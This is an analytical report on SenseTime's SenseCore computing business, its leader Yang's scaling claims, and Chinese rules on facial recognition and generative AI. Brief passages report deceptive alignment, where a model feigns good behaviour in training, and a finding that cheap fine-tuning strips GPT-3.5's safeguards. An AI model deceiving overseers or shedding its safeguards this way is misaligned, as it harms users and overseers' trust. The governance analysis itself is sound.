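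- It may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would do the job.
- It may not install the equipment in private spaces such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets.
- It must register with the authorities once it stores the facial data of 100,000 people.

The second rule would have helped Guo. It also directly affects the business Yang built up, because banks and apps that use face checks must often offer an alternative.

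The rules restrict the other two uses much less. The police can justify their cameras on grounds of public security, and state bodies don't need consent to carry out their legal duties. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the 2025 measures jointly with the internet regulator. The measures also exempt research and the training of algorithms, and they define facial recognition as identifying individuals, so software that only sorts people by ethnicity seems to fall outside them. Chinese law therefore protects people most against the mildest use of the technology and gives SenseTime little reason to refuse a police customer.

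## Computing power, large models and who answers for their safety

SenseCore rents computing power to other organisations, which use it to train and run their own AI models. SenseTime wrote its ethics rules for its own products, but Yang's business contributes to AI that SenseTime neither designs nor sells.

### Yang's case for shared infrastructure

Yang explained the thinking behind SenseCore at a technology summit held by the internet company Sohu in May 2022. He argued that basic science had slowed over the previous 40 years and that AI could speed it up again. According to SenseCore's summary of the speech, he listed four established routes to discovery: generalising from experience, deducing from theory, simulating on computers, and using deep learning to find patterns in large amounts of data. None of these explains a leap of genius like Einstein's general theory of relativity. Yang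 thought machines might learn to make such leaps too, and called theirs "machine conjectures".

His examples don't really fit the idea. One was AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is a great achievement but not a new theory. The other was DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion, in which an AI learned in simulation to control the plasma inside a real experimental reactor. DeepMind and several mathematicians had already published a better example in December 2021, when machine learning led them to new conjectures, including one about knots. The prediction itself has held up well. In July 2026 SenseCore and five research institutions began a joint platform for scientific discovery, according to Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site.

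The rest of the speech was about cost. Yang said many useful applications of AI never got built because solving each problem separately was too expensive. Each application becomes cheaper if many users share the same computing centres and adapt the same large models, so he called for "universal, open, and shared" infrastructure. This is a good argument, but sharing also spreads faults. SenseTime acknowledged this a year later in its 2023 guidance on large models, writing that the risks in a foundation model (one that others build on) spread with every application that uses it.

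Yang said that gathering more data and using it more widely requires AI infrastructure, and that "proper data security and privacy protection are also required". That was his only sentence on privacy, and he said more about how many Nvidia chips Meta was buying. At a computing conference that July, he asked how companies could pool their scattered data while balancing privacy and security, according to SenseTime's *Streamline the Closed Loop from Computing Power Innovation to Industrial Value* (2022). He presented SenseCore as the solution but didn't explain how it would strike that balance.

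Yang named the "smart city", in which software helps to run a city by analysing large amounts of video, as one use for this computing power. China Daily (2025) lists security among the businesses whose commercial launch he oversaw, so he knew that market. Such systems raise the same problem of consent as police cameras.

### Checking two of the figures

According to SenseCore's summary of the May speech, the number of parameters in a single AI model (the values it adjusts as it learns) had grown 300,000 to 400,000-fold since 2014, or doubled every three months. These claims contradict each other. Growing 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings, or roughly one every five months over about eight years. Doubling every three months for eight years would have multiplied the number of parameters by about four billion.

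The figure probably comes from the growth in computing used for training, not the growth in parameters. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000 times since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Parameters grew much more slowly. VGG-16, a leading image model of 2014, had about 138 million. Google's PaLM, published a month before Yang's speech, had 540 billion, about 3,900 times as many.

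By July, Yang was applying the claim to computing. He said that the computing needs of the most complex models doubled every three to four months and had grown by hundreds of thousands of times in six years. These figures are consistent if the doubling time is four months, since 18 doublings in six years multiply the need by about 260,000. But that doubling time was probably out of date, because Sevilla and colleagues had estimated in February 2022 that the computing used in training was doubling about every six months. At their rate it grows fourfold in a year, while at OpenAI's rate it grows more than elevenfold.

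Yang also said that ten times as much data may produce a hundred times the capability "or even more". Published scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, show nothing like this. They describe a model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that, for models large enough to make use of the data, loss falls in proportion to D^-0.095, where D is the amount of data. Ten times the data therefore lowers the loss by about 20%.

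Two months before Yang's speech, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed formula:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A and B are constants. Ten times the data cuts the last term roughly in half and leaves the other two unchanged. A 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues put the data exponent at about 0.37, which would make data more valuable, but ten times the data would still cut the term by only 57%.

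Yang could reply that customers care about what a model can do, not about its loss. In a made-up example, a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If more data raises its accuracy on each step from 50% to 80%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 10.7%, about 110 times as high. Schaeffer and colleagues argued similarly in 2023 that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. So Yang's ratio is possible for a particular task, but it can't be a general rule. In this example, even a perfect model would raise the 10.7% success rate only about ninefold.

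Later research has cast doubt on whether companies can keep improving models simply by adding data. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times helps models almost as much as new text, but that further repetition soon stops helping. Pooling many companies' records may therefore help less than expected from their volume, because the records overlap. In a later white paper on AI infrastructure, SenseTime itself expected large models to have learned from all high-quality human text by 2026. Since 2024, developers have also made large gains by training models to reason step by step and letting them compute for longer before answering. These developments weaken Yang's claim about data but strongly support his bet on computing power.

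The error also affects the case for privacy. If every tenfold increase in data brought a hundredfold gain, a company would have a strong reason to collect personal records on a huge scale. With diminishing returns, each tenfold increase is harder to justify than the one before.

### Chinese chips and cheap tokens

SenseCore's main computing centre, in Shanghai, opened in early 2022 with a peak capacity of 3,740 petaflops per second (P), where one P is a thousand trillion calculations a second. In the May speech, Yang equated more than 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips with about 5,000 P, so the centre had the power of roughly 12,000 A100s if SenseTime counted the same way.

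In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the A100 and other advanced AI chips to all of China. SenseTime already needed a licence for US technology because of the Entity List. Washington has since tightened and loosened the chip rules several times, which makes it hard to plan a data centre around American chips.

Yang had started preparing for Chinese chips before this. At the first general meeting of the computing alliance he chairs, apparently ICPA's in September 2021, he said that large models would be an important trend and depend on strong computing power. ijiwei reported that SenseTime and a standards institute under China's industry ministry opened a joint laboratory at the meeting to test AI chips and unify the testing standards. Yang wanted the laboratory to become an authority on AI standards in Shanghai and later help build national ones. SenseTime's *Review of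 Forum Outcomes* (2022) describes a June 2022 forum where ICPA also brought officials and companies together to discuss the software frameworks that connect chips to applications.

Common standards are useful because a program written for one company's chip often runs badly on another's. Buyers who can switch suppliers easily also get better prices. The standards are probably the clearest case of Yang helping to make rules, but they cover how well chips perform, and SenseTime is a large customer of the companies whose chips the laboratory would test.

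By 2025 Yang's main themes were cost and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. When SenseTime launched SenseCore 2.0 that year, he promised to "embrace" open source and offer better value for money, according to ijiwei. SenseTime also reported that it had worked with a large customer to train a model for a month on 5,000 Chinese chips of different kinds, using 80% of the chips' computing power. Training on mixed chips at this scale is difficult because a slow chip can hold up the fast ones and a single failure can stop the whole run.

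The business has since moved towards selling tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes and generates. In July 2026 SenseCore was handling 2.42 trillion tokens a day and expected to reach 10 trillion by the fourth quarter, according to NetEase. It gets more out of Chinese chips by combining different types. At the SenseCore forum that month, the computer scientist Zheng Weimin recommended a related method that uses different hardware to process a prompt and generate the answer, Sina reported.

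SenseCore claims that its mixed system delivers 1.25 times as much for the money as Nvidia's H series, but it named neither the chip nor the prices it used for the comparison. The choice of chip matters because the H series ranges from the H100 to the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules.

The planned growth is large:

| Project | Computing power | Status |
|---|---|---|
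| Shanghai | 3,740 P | In operation since 2022 (figure for that year) |
| Yancheng, eastern China | 3,000 P | First phase |
| Kunming, south-western China | About 10,000 P | Announced in December 2026 |
| Hong Kong | 40,000 P | Target for 2030 |
| Satellites | More than 10,000 P | Target for 2030, with about 1,000 satellites |

Leiphone's *商汤大装置携手昆明市呈贡区，打造万P国产智算集群* (2026) reported the Kunming plan. NetEase reported the others, except Shanghai's, and plans for a cluster of Chinese chips in Saudi Arabia. Totals in P can mislead because they depend on how precisely the chips calculate. Huawei rates its newest system at 1,000 P in one number format and 2,000 P in a less precise one, according to China Securities Journal's *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场* (2026). An executive at the chip designer Moore Threads told the newspaper that demand exceeds supply and compared today's computing centres to railways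 and motorways. His company sells chips, so he has a reason to encourage more building, but SenseCore's token figures suggest that the demand is real.

In these speeches and interviews, Yang treats AI as a technology for all industries and doesn't discuss what might happen if it matches human abilities in general, how to test a model for safety, or what governments should regulate. By contrast, SenseCore product manager Lu Guoqiang warned in 2026 that the chance of losing control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, was rising exponentially, according to Science and Technology Daily. He argued that companies must redesign their infrastructure for agents. Yang's view of this danger would be worth knowing because he runs SenseCore's infrastructure.

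### SenseTime's guidance on large models

SenseTime published its first full guidance on large models in July 2023. In his opening letter, Tian Feng calls for "three-dimensional alignment", where alignment means making AI pursue what people intend and value. First, a model should follow its user's intentions as well as human values, social customs and the law. Second, people should align with each other by agreeing on shared values across cultures. Third, people, technology and the environment should be aligned.

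This is broader and less precise than most definitions of alignment. Tian doesn't say what a model should do when its user wants something the law forbids, or when a law conflicts with the universal values he hopes for. SenseTime defined the safety tests for its chatbot, SenseChat, as tests of political and ethical sensitivity. That standard was more local than Tian's, because topics that are politically sensitive in Beijing are often ordinary conversation elsewhere.

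SenseCore's work on efficiency should help limit its environmental impact. The company reports producing 80% more tokens per yuan of electricity, but it expects its token service to grow 25-fold in 2026. If both figures applied to the whole service, its electricity bill would still grow about 14-fold.

The practical part of the guidance is better than the letter. SenseTime described screening its training data, trying to trick its models into revealing private information, and filtering both what users type and what the models produce. It also fed the test results back into training. Oddly, SenseTime listed safety tests for its image and 3D generators, but only accuracy, robustness and privacy tests for SenseAvatar, which makes videos of digital people. None of the tests it described checked whether someone could use SenseAvatar to impersonate a real person. SenseTime did sell software to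 detect such fakes, and more than ten banks used it.

SenseTime wrote that its models handled risk rather well compared with leading models worldwide, but it gave the results only to selected recipients, for security reasons. It makes sense to withhold the exact prompts that break a model, but scores and failure rates are much less dangerous to publish, and without them outsiders can't check the comparison.

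In December 2023 SenseTime published a more technical study, *大模型可信赖研究报告*, with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu contributed. The study groups the risks of large models into software, data, the model itself and the content it generates. It also warns of "deceptive" alignment, in which a model learns during training to earn rewards by seeming to behave well.

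The software risks are the most relevant to SenseCore. An attacker who breaks into a computing centre could steal a customer's model and data or plant malicious code. SenseTime and CAICT recommend encryption, strict access controls, and a separate secure area for each task, measures that a computing provider can hardly leave to its customers.

### What a provider must do before release

China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to companies or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Before launching such a service, a provider must do most of the following:

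1. Use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect copyright, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal data.
2. Test the model. A technical standard of February 2024 requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable, and the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
3. Pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots.
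4. Prepare the labels that identify AI-generated content, and a way for users to complain.

The content rules are partly political. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate material that threatens state power. The rules also ban discrimination, violence and false information. A provider that finds illegal content after release must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

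Chinese rules in force since 1 September 2025 require two kinds of label on AI-generated content: one that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video, and one hidden in the file's data that names the provider. SenseTime was already using visible marks and hidden watermarks in July 2023. Earlier rules on synthetic media, in force since that January, already required providers to add unobtrusive marks to generated content, and clear labels where it could mislead the public. The labelling system still works poorly overall. CAICT found in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that many AI-made videos have no label and that hidden labels easily disappear when someone edits or compresses a file.

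Much of SenseTime's 2023 guidance therefore overlaps with what the law required at about the same time. SenseTime cited the government's draft, which was published in April. The company's guidance goes further than the law on fairness, explanation and the environment, where a weak result is less likely to prevent it from getting permission to launch.

### When a customer trains the model

Under the 2023 measures, the provider is whoever uses generative AI to offer the service, including through a programming interface. If a company rents SenseCore's chips, trains its own chatbot and opens it to the public, that company must answer for what the chatbot generates. SenseTime still has to protect the computing centre and the data inside it.

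If the customer builds on SenseTime's own model, the two share responsibility. SenseTime must file the model for public use, and the customer normally registers its application with the local internet regulator. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a customer picks an open-source model such as DeepSeek from SenseCore's catalogue and adapts it, which SenseCore 2.0 reduced to a few clicks. DeepSeek made the model, the customer changed it and SenseCore runs it. The customer is still the most obvious provider, but SenseCore may be one too if it offers the model to the public through its own interface.

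A customer who is legally responsible for a model's safety may not be able to ensure it. CAICT notes that companies using someone else's model often can't see how it was trained and can only add safeguards around it. Adapting a model can also undo the original developer's safety work, so a model that was safe in the catalogue may be unsafe by the time it reaches the public. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 US cents, was enough to break its safeguards. Even harmless training data could weaken them.

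SenseTime's ethics review doesn't appear to cover the models customers build on SenseCore. The review starts when one of the company's own product teams proposes a product, so a customer's model never enters it. The committee may well have reviewed SenseCore itself, which SenseTime's 2025 handbook presents as a way to make AI cheaper and more widespread, but the published review procedure has no step for checking what customers build with it. SenseTime's contracts may forbid harmful uses, but a ban would help only if someone enforces it.

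A reasonable argument for not monitoring customers is that a hospital or a rival AI company wouldn't rent computing power from a provider that read its files. SenseTime offers a "data sandbox", in which a customer can adapt a model without SenseTime seeing the data or the customer seeing the original model. This protects privacy, but it also means SenseTime can't tell whether the customer is training a medical assistant or a tool for fraud.

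Testing the finished model would avoid much of this conflict, because a tester can question a model without reading its training data. SenseTime already sells such tests under the name SenseTrust. It could require a test before hosting any model for the public, with stricter checks for the largest training runs. Some customers would move to a cheaper competitor that required no test, and others would cheat by changing the model afterwards. The requirement would matter most for the centres in Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia, because China's generative AI measures don't cover services offered only to people outside the mainland. As head of SenseCore, Yang could propose the requirement without waiting for a new law.
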